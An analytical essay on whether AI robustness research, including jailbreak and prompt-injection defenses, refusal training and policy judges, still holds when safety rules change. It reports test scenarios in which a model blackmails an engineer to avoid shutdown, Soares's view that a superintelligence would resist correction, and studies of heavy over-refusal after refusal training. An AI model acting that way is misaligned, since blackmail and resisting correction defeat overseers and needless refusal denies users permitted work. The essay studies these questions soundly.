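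In some impossibility theorems, the specification is part of the construction. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for every language model, there is a second model and a standard of harm such that all of the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. The proof assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve. It doesn't show that filters fail for a particular developer's rules. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial if harm is easy to recognize, as it was in the purple experiment. A developer who adopts new rules would therefore have to check again whether violations are hard to recognize.

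Their theorem about filtering prompts differs because its construction changes the model rather than the standard. The construction hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, because the filter has to run much faster.

Theorems can also establish a limit on how well training could do. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward a model can reach for a given amount of change from the original model. The limit depends on an ideal reward model, which scores every output correctly. The paper applies the same mathematics to safety and to text summarization. In both, it finds that simply generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one comes close to the limit. Anyone using the result must supply the ideal reward, or at least an approximation.

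### Testing against attackers who know the defense

The most useful lesson from robustness research may be to test a defense against *adaptive* attackers, who know how it works and design their attacks around it. In the purple experiment, a defense that rejected odd-looking prompts stopped every attack until the team adapted its attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also get past defenses against jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

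The paper cites earlier work on adaptive attacks against defenses for adversarial examples. The specifications in the two fields have little in common, since one might say that a picture shows a tortoise and the other that a chatbot should not help with weapons. The use of adaptive attacks carried over anyway because, whatever the specification, designers fit a defense to the attacks they have seen, and a real attacker can look for others.

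The practice does need a specification, because an attacker has to know what to look for. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get finished answers out of the homework helper and succeed 20 times, for an attack success rate of 2%. The school then also forbids hints that reveal the first step of a solution. When the testers reread the stored replies, they might find such hints or finished answers in 150 of them. But the new rate of 15% would probably be too low, because nobody was trying to get hints. A pupil who wanted the first step would ask for it, and try other ways of asking if the model refused.

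If the school relaxed a rule instead, rereading the attempts would work better. The testers could drop those that sought content the school now allows and keep the rest, but they would still need a new test for over-refusal.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, offer another lesson that doesn't depend on particular rules, which is to count violations on every path an AI agent can take. They gave seven open-weight models a tool for fetching web pages, then asked each model to use a certain page for a harmful task. A model could call the tool or answer from what it already knew. The total rate of harmful answers is therefore

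*P*(harm) = *P*(call) *P*(harm | call) + *P*(no call) *P*(harm | no call).

Mistral-7B's total rate of harmful answers was 67.2%, and it often gave them without calling the tool. It called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests. Testers who looked only at what happened after a tool call would therefore find harmful answers to at most 7.8% of the requests, and the model would seem fairly safe.

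The formula works for any definition of harm, but the 67.2% figure depends on the definition that Nawal and colleagues used. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted 3 and above as harmful. They did not count fetching the page as harmful in itself, because the tool only reads. Under a rule that forbids an agent even to look up material for a harmful task, every one of these calls would be a violation, even when the model then declined to help.

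### How models refuse

If recognizing a forbidden request and refusing it are separate processes inside a model, developers might be able to change what triggers a refusal without teaching the model to refuse again. A model's robustness might then carry over to new rules, at least if it came from the refusal process.

According to Nawal and colleagues, earlier work shows that models can represent harmfulness and refusal differently. Their own experiments suggest that refusing in words and declining to act are also partly separate. In about a third of the cases when a model called the tool for a harmful task, it also wrote a refusal. Training models to refuse harmful requests in text reduced harmful tool calls in some models but didn't eliminate them. A developer who changed the rules for either text or tool calls therefore could not assume that the model's behavior in the other would change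 to match.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, asked whether models refuse in the same way when their reasons differ. A model should decline to give a phone number for a fictional person because there isn't one, and it may decline to give a private individual's number because that would invade their privacy. They built 213 sets of matching prompts, and each set had one request of each kind and two similar requests that a model should answer.

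They then examined the internal states of six models, three ordinary chat models and three versions with further refusal training. For each kind of refusal, they calculated the average difference between the model's internal state on a prompt it should refuse and on the matching prompt it should answer. The differences for the two kinds of refusal pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction.

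But the two kinds of refusal also differed. A simple classifier trained to recognize safety refusals from these internal states was right about 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge refusals. One trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The clearest differences appeared in the models' last layers, where the shared direction was linked to words such as "sorry" and the part specific to safety was linked to words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

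Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. If so, different kinds of refusal share that first step, and a developer who changes the rules could try to leave it alone and change only what leads to it. A developer who instead makes the model less willing to refuse in general, to allow explicit fiction, might find that it also invents phone numbers it would previously have declined to give. Son and colleagues expect that general refusal training may affect both kinds of refusal but did not test this.

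It also seems possible to make refusal depend on a condition unrelated to harm. For example, models refuse some harmless requests for lack of knowledge, such as a request for a fictional person's number. When Son and colleagues added a refusal direction to a model's internal state, it refused more of the harmless requests that it would normally answer, though the effect was much stronger in some models than in others. They also cite Lee and others' *Programming refusal with conditional activation steering* (2025), which makes this kind of intervention depend on a condition. In principle, a developer could use any condition that a program can detect in the model's input or internal state. Someone would still have to choose the condition, and its resistance to attack would depend on how hard the detector was to fool.

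How a model produces refusals internally also affects its robustness. Coalson and Hong (2026) found in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that refusals in several models involved more than one internal feature but depended heavily on a single one. They compare this to a safety system that lets everything through when one part fails. Their training method makes a model learn several independent ways of refusing, so that the others still work if an attack suppresses one. On average, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against the trained models 1.6% of the time, and the models still answered 88.5% of the harmless prompts.

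The mathematics of this method includes no category of harm. The method uses lists of 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, and a developer with other rules could supply other lists. But a model with several independent ways of refusing explicit fiction might be harder to retrain if a developer later decides to allow such fiction, because each of them could still cause a refusal. Coalson and Hong did not test this.

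Of the findings here, those about how models refuse come closest to needing no specification. Son and colleagues kept only sets of prompts in which all six models refused the first two and answered the other two, so the results describe what the models do, whether or not that behavior is desirable. This choice also excludes the borderline requests on which rules are most likely to differ. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and further training could change how they refuse.

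### Teaching cases and teaching reasons

Developers usually teach rules through examples of right and wrong behavior. A model that also learned the reasons for the rules might apply them in situations the examples didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. It used fictional situations in which a model working on its own can reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

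The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant did nothing wrong. The average rate of misbehavior across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

The team then changed how it produced the training examples. While the model wrote its responses, it received extra instructions, for example to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. The team removed these instructions before training. The resulting examples more often discussed why the assistant should not take the unethical option, and training on the best version reduced misbehavior to about 3%.

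The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice, with no situations like the blackmail one. About 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of this advice worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of the earlier examples. It also improved the model's results on a broader set of automated tests, where training directly on such situations had not helped.

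This is good evidence that teaching reasons can help a model behave well in new situations, but some of the improvement may have come from better advice rather than better reasons, because Claude also rewrote the advice to follow Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on it. It is also the step that uses the specification most directly, because Claude was given the relevant section of the constitution.

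The conversations and the blackmail tests differ greatly, but Kutasov and colleagues judged both by the same principles. Their experiment shows that good behavior can carry over from one situation to another, but doesn't test whether it carries over from one constitution to another. Even transfer between situations is unreliable. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

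The recipe should work for many specifications. A company with different principles could put its own document through the same process and generate new advice. But the recipe needs rules that somebody can give reasons for. A model could learn why it should not blackmail people, but the only reason it could learn for a ban on the word "purple" is that the developer wants one.

Training a model on the reasons for its rules might make some rules easier to change. For example, if a model refuses many kinds of requests because they would invade someone's privacy, a developer who revises the privacy principle might not have to correct each kind separately. Learning reasons could also make a change harder, because a model that has learned good arguments for the old rule may apply them to cases that the new rule allows. Researchers could test this by training one model on cases and another on reasons,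 then revising one principle and comparing how many new examples each model needs to learn the change.

### What to redo and what to relabel

When the specification changes, developers can usually keep the prompts in a dataset, but they may need to change the labels. For example, a request for explicit fiction is still useful for testing whether a model now allows it. How much work relabeling takes depends on what the original team recorded.

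If the team recorded only which of two answers was better, someone has to judge the pairs again under a new specification. A program can often work out the new labels if the team recorded facts about each item. Lyu and Rahmani's preference pairs and the images in PolicyShiftBench can both be relabeled this way, provided that the new rules depend on recorded facts.

Finer scores also help. Because Nawal and colleagues' judge graded answers from 1 to 5, a stricter developer could count every answer scoring 2 or more as harmful without rerunning the judge. The scores would not help someone who wanted to allow one kind of content and forbid another, because a score of 4 doesn't show what made the answer harmful.

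Answers that a model is trained to imitate are harder to reuse. Coalson and Hong had the original model write the training answers, then used keywords to remove refusals from the harmless set. Suppose a developer moved requests for explicit fiction from the harmful list to the harmless one. The original model would still refuse most of them, and the keyword filter would remove those refusals, leaving few examples of the behavior the new model was supposed to learn. The developer would need answers from another model or from people.

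Developers can immediately give the new text to a judge that reads a written policy, but the judge may not apply it. Several guardrail models kept blocking content after researchers deleted the rule against it. Developers therefore have to label a sample of answers under the new rules and measure the judge's errors again. A judge that learned its policy in training needs retraining before they do this.

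A chat model needs retraining or new instructions too, and then its developers have to attack it again.

| Product | Can one state it without a specification? | Does it work for any specification? | What carries over to new rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems about prompts and filters | No | Often, if the rule meets the assumptions | The theorem, but not the particular attack |
| Adaptive testing | No, because attackers need a goal | Yes, if a judge can recognize violations | The practice |
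| Attack success rates | No | No, each belongs to one set of rules | Stored answers, after someone judges them again |
| Findings about how models refuse | Mostly | Mostly, since they describe what models do | The finding, until retraining changes the model |
| Training recipes | Some formulas, but not the training itself | Many, if someone can supply examples or reasons | The recipe |
| Datasets | The prompts, but not the labels | No | Prompts and recorded facts |
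| Judges | No | Only those that read a policy, and imperfectly | The software, but not the measured error rates |
| Trained weights | No | No | An unknown share of the robustness |

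## Whether robustness research is a good hedge when people disagree about the rules

Some products of robustness research outlast a change of rules, while developers have to redo others. Someone who can't predict which rules will prevail may still see the research as a safe investment. The argument goes like this:

1. Whatever the right target is, an AI system must keep to it under pressure.
2. Robustness research makes systems better at this for any target.
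3. So the research is worth doing before people settle their disagreement about the target.

This argument treats robustness research as a hedge because it is useful however the disagreement about the rules ends. That doesn't quite follow, because research that helps enforce any set of rules may do harm if the wrong rules prevail, just as a stronger lock can help a kidnapper. The argument also has to assume that this harm would be smaller than the benefit.

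### Whose pressure a system should resist

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for an explicit love scene, and it refuses. She then pastes in her last chapter and asks the chatbot to continue it, and it writes the scene. If the model is supposed to follow the developer's rules, and these forbid explicit writing, she has jailbroken it. If it is supposed to do what the user intends, it should have written the scene the first time, and the refusal was the only failure. A defense that stopped her second attempt would make the model better at following the developer's rules but worse at doing what she intended.

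The user's interests are yet another target. A recovering gambler who bypasses a model's refusal to recommend online casinos gets what he intends, but probably not what is good for him.

The table compares how two targets judge the same events.

| What happens | Target: the user's intentions | Target: the developer's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A user rewords a forbidden request and gets an answer | The model did its job | The model failed |
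| Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant forward the user's private emails | The model failed | The model failed, under almost any rules |
| A shopping assistant recommends the developer's own products, as instructed, to a user who asked for the cheapest | The model failed | The model did its job |

The first premise holds for both targets, since each gives the model something to withstand. However, the targets call for different research. Supporters of either have reason to want defenses against hidden text on web pages, but training a model to resist its own user is mainly a drawback for someone who wants the model to serve that user.

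The user's intentions can't be the whole target, because hardly anyone wants a model to help a user who intends to poison a reservoir. Excluding that case requires a rule that limits what users may get. Nearly everyone accepts this particular rule, so how far the same argument applies depends on how many other rules are as widely accepted.

Another objection is that some targets require a system to change its behavior when given a good reason. Suppose the school lets its homework helper show solutions after the deadline, and a pupil correctly points out that the deadline has passed. A helper that still refuses is resisting a good reason. A system that serves people's ideal preferences, roughly what they would want if they were better informed, should also adjust when someone gives it better information.

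The same goes for correction. Soares expects a fully superintelligent AI to have settled on a particular goal and to stop people from changing it. Anyone who wants to be able to correct an AI's mistakes would consider this stability a disaster.

Defenders of the premise can say that "pressure" means only illegitimate pressure, such as lies and tricks. That makes the premise hard to deny, but someone still has to decide which pressure is illegitimate and whose corrections count. For example, a developer who trains a model to resist false claims about deadlines also has to make sure it still accepts true ones.

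### How much the rulebooks have in common

The second premise is plausible for training recipes, many of which work with any rules for which someone can supply examples. It is much less certain for trained models. The best reply is that this uncertainty matters little because nearly all rulebooks have some central rules in common. If every developer forbids help with nerve agents, a model that withstands attacks on that rule is better for all of them, even if they disagree about explicit fiction.

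Published comparisons of policies give this reply some support, though less than one might expect. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) analyzes 16 policies from nine AI developers and eight government policies from the EU, the US and China line by line, and sorts the risks into 45 mid-level categories. Only four of these appear in every company's policy: harassment, two categories concerning privacy, and a general one for other unlawful activities. Three more are each missing from only one policy, including child sexual abuse content, which Baidu's user agreement did not mention.

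*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as of November 2025. All five companies covered four of the 15 categories: illegal activities, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the platform. Three companies had a category on sexually explicit content, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had one on developing weapons.

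These counts probably understate the agreement. xAI's terms had no separate category on weapons, but they forbade illegal activities, which include making nerve agents. The policies also regulate what users may do, which is not quite the same as what a model may write. A ban on evading an account suspension, for example, counts as a rule against platform abuse but barely restricts a model's outputs.

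In other ways the counts overstate the agreement, because companies can share a category and disagree about what belongs in it. *AIR 2024* divides harassment into 11 forms, such as threats, trolling and cursing. The most thorough policies, from Cohere and DeepSeek, cover six each, but based on the totals alone, they could have as few as one in common. Davidson and colleagues found that Anthropic counts everyone under 18 as a minor, while DeepSeek's terms refer to 18 or the minimum age in the user's country.

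Governments seem to agree on a different set of rules. *AIR 2024* reports that the EU, the US and China share seven categories, although its text lists ten. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), which uses the same categories, gives a shorter list. Both lists include automated decisions, privacy violations, discrimination, and advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine. Neither includes weapons or child abuse, the usual examples of shared rules.

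Governments may still forbid either one, since older laws often cover the conduct already and a policy on AI may not need to. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 prohibitions on AI, concentrated in manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice, where existing law already forbids the underlying conduct and provides a way to enforce the ban. Only a handful of jurisdictions have prohibitions on what an AI system is capable of, as opposed to what someone does with it.

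Some rules are clearly local. According to *AIR 2024*, only Chinese regulations and the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu have a category for disrupting social order, which includes subverting state authority. The paper says some Chinese regulations amount to censorship.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat safety requirements as set by local regulations and cultural norms. They extracted rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions and wrote test cases in the language of each source. People agreed with the resulting labels 81.6% of the time on average. So even after someone has chosen a rulebook, people sometimes disagree about how to apply it.

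### How models do on two companies' rulebooks

Policies that look different on paper might still call for similar behavior. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested this with Anthropic's constitution for Claude and the December 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. They turned each rule into four test prompts, ranging from a direct request to an adversarial one, and gave the same prompts to models from several companies.

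Their results support treating robustness research as a hedge. Every model scored higher on Anthropic's document, including models from companies that wrote neither document, so Anthropic's seems easier to follow. After Rhodes and Singer subtracted this difference, two Claude models scored 3.8 and 2.5 points higher on their own company's rules, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7 points lower on its own company's. All three differences could be due to chance. The four models that completed every test ranked in the same order on both documents.

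On the strictest rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, GPT-4o broke the rule in 36.2% of tests and the Claude models in about 19%. A model that follows one company's rules well apparently tends to follow the other's well too. GPT-4o is an old model, released before that edition of the Model Spec, so its higher violation rate doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has trouble enforcing its own rules. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, did better.

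However, Rhodes and Singer left out 87 rules from the two documents because testing them would have required asking for content that the providers prohibit. These were more than a fifth of the otherwise suitable rules, and they include most of what jailbreak research studies. Rhodes and Singer expect models to follow these rules more reliably than the others, which is likely for plain requests. But the test can't show whether resistance to jailbreaks carries over between the two rulebooks. It also compares two American companies that make general-purpose assistants, whose rules probably differ less than those of a children's tutor and a publisher of erotic fiction.

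### What a shared core is worth

An example shows how much a large overlap between rulebooks helps. Suppose two rulebooks forbid the same 80 requests in a test, and the stricter one forbids 20 more. A defense blocks 90% of each group.

| | Stricter rulebook | Looser rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests blocked | 90 of 100 | 72 of 80 |
| Forbidden requests answered | 10 | 8 |
| Attack success | 10% | 10% |
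| Allowed requests blocked | none in the test | 18 of 20 |

Under the looser rulebook, one in five of the defense's refusals is a mistake. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate would think the defense suited either rulebook, because the rate is the same under both.

The defense may still be worth having. Suppose that without it the model would answer everything, and that wrongly refusing a request is *w* times as bad as answering a forbidden one. For the looser developer, the defense is then worth 72 − 18*w*, which is positive when *w* is below 4. Most developers would consider refusing a story much less serious than answering a request for weapons, so the hedge works well when the rules overlap this much.

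But real users don't send requests in these proportions. If a chatbot received 10 requests from the shared core for every 990 that only the stricter rulebook forbids, the same defense would stop 9 harmful answers and refuse 891 allowed requests, or 99 mistakes for each success. Some people would accept that ratio to block instructions for making a nerve agent, but few would accept it to block an insult.

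The obvious remedy is to train the model only on the rules people agree on. This works only if that training doesn't change how the model answers disputed requests.

### Training on political refusals

Refusal training can change how a model responds to requests well beyond those used in the training. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that would refuse to write political propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same subjects. They point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant might use the same model but need different limits on political requests.

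The researchers generated about 40,000 political requests that the model, Qwen3-8B, should refuse. They instructed the model to write a refusal to each one, and a separate model checked that each answer was a refusal. The first attempt failed for almost 20% of the requests, so they tried again with stronger instructions until only 0.2% still failed. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting refusals, without any examples of requests it should answer.

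| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Political requests refused, as intended | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 74.0% |

Training on one disputed rule about political persuasion almost eliminated unsafe responses on the general benchmarks, which include HarmBench and have little to do with that subject. The first two rows of the table alone would look like excellent evidence for the hedge, since a company could train on whatever rules it liked and still improve robustness on the core rules everyone shares.

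The third row suggests a less attractive explanation, that the model may simply have become much more willing to refuse in general. The harmless requests were the 250 XSTest prompts that look dangerous but aren't. The model refused about 5 of them before training and 185 afterwards. We can check this explanation roughly with *d*′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a model tells two groups of requests apart. If we treat the political requests as the ones to refuse and the XSTest prompts as the ones to answer, *d*′ falls from about 0.7 to 0.4. The two groups come from different sources, so these figures are only indicative, but they give no sign that the model learned to discriminate better.

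López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in safety can't be separated from the rise in over-refusal. The figures come from one model at one point in its training. When the researchers repeated some other training runs with a different random seed, over-refusal changed by at most 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 72-point rise.

Over-refusal on this scale is avoidable. In a related experiment, the researchers added about 5,000 political requests that the model should answer. On new pairs of similar requests, wrongful refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. They also cite better results from ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trains on many kinds of harmful requests. It cut unsafe responses on the same three benchmarks to an average of about 5.6%, with 1.2% over-refusal.

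But to add these examples, someone has to decide which political requests a model should answer, and the study's choices show how disputed this can be. In one pair, the model should explain the role of the Australian Border Force in the country's 2020 refugee policy but refuse to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. In another, it should refuse to write a compelling argument for permanently disbanding Pakistan's army.

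Newspapers print such opinions, and a debating society might want an assistant that can argue for them. Under that society's rules, many of the 84.8% "correct" refusals would be over-refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is a normative choice, not an objective fact.

### Better enforcement of rules one rejects

Refusing to condemn a border agency might be merely annoying. In other cases, people have strong reasons to want a rule to fail.

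Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that alignment methods are "purpose-agnostic", which is close to the premise that they work for any target, and see this as a danger. According to reports they cite, China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A company can train a model to decline these prompts in the same way it would train one to decline requests for weapons.

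Suppose a student gets such a model to discuss the 1989 massacre at Tiananmen Square by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. A jailbreak benchmark built on the regulator's list would count this as a successful attack, and a better defense would stop it. Someone who considers the rule illegitimate should see that better defense as a harm.

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because they think it is necessary to prevent serious harm. They suggest a limited definition of misuse that people with different politics might accept. It covers uses that violate internationally recognized human rights, and uses that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. But applying this definition takes judgment too. For example, supporters of a ban on hate speech and people who consider such a ban censorship both appeal to human rights.

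It can also be hard to tell from outside which kind of rule a model is enforcing. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) show Qwen 2.5 32B refusing a question that is sensitive in China but answering a comparable one about France. To separate censorship from safety, they reduce each political prompt to its topics and ask whether the model can answer questions about them. If it still refuses, they count this as censorship, which they find in most of the seven models they tested. The method assumes that a plain question about a topic is harmless, which is reasonable in most cases but is also a rule about what a model should answer.

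In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave what may be the best defense of doing this research even when people disagree about the rules. He distinguished alignment, the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants, from how companies use it. If researchers solve the technical problem, developers can decide whether their systems write sexual content or comment on politics. Developers can make different choices, customers can pick the system they like, and legislators can set limits. Christiano thought people should prefer this to leaving such behavior to the accidents of training. His main reason for the work was to avoid a catastrophe such as human extinction, which people can oppose even if they disagree about sexual content.

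Christiano also worried that companies would use alignment to make extremely cautious and inoffensive systems, and that people annoyed by these systems would turn against alignment. In a reply, Stephen Casper agreed with this worry but rejected the general idea that work on existential safety is separate from near-term applications.

Christiano's defense is convincing where people can choose between chatbots. A novelist who dislikes one chatbot's rules can use another, so better enforcement by the first company does her little harm. The student may have no such alternative, because a government can require every company in the country to enforce the same list. Weak enforcement may then be the student's only way to get an answer. Whether robustness research is a good hedge therefore depends partly on how many developers there are and who can give them orders.

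Even if the research does more good than harm, it may not be the best use of a researcher's time. Someone unsure about the rules could also work on settling them or on making trained models easier to change, and the hedge argument includes no comparison with these options.

### The reply that goals are not refusals

Defenders of the general claim can answer that most of this misses their point. Soares's claim is about giving a powerful mind a stable goal, and a novelist who gets a chatbot to write a love scene has not affected such a goal.

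This is a fair answer to the political-refusal study, because over-refusal in a small chat model is no evidence about whether the same knowledge would let someone build either a diamond maximizer or a graphite maximizer. Soares may be right that the hard part is the same for both.

But the answer also removes support for most current robustness research. If stable goals and refusals are different things, a company can't use Soares's view to argue that its jailbreak defenses are useful for any target. It would need evidence that learning to train refusals helps researchers learn to create stable goals. Reliable refusals alone wouldn't be that evidence, since even a crude keyword filter can produce them.

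The reply does identify a case in which the hedge is much stronger. Suppose someone values a future under her own preferred target at 100 and a future under a powerful AI that nobody managed to aim at 0. If she values a future under her opponents' target at 20, learning to aim AI is worthwhile for her whoever ends up choosing the target. If she values it at −50, and her own side has a probability *p* of choosing, the expected value is

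100*p* − 50(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than one third.

Soares and others expect an unaimed superintelligence to kill everyone, so they would see almost any human target as an improvement. For them, research on aiming is a good hedge even if people they strongly disagree with choose the target. With today's chatbots, the alternative to better enforcement is usually a model that users can sometimes talk out of its rules. That is clearly worse when the rule forbids help with nerve agents, but many people would prefer it when the rule bans discussing Tiananmen Square.
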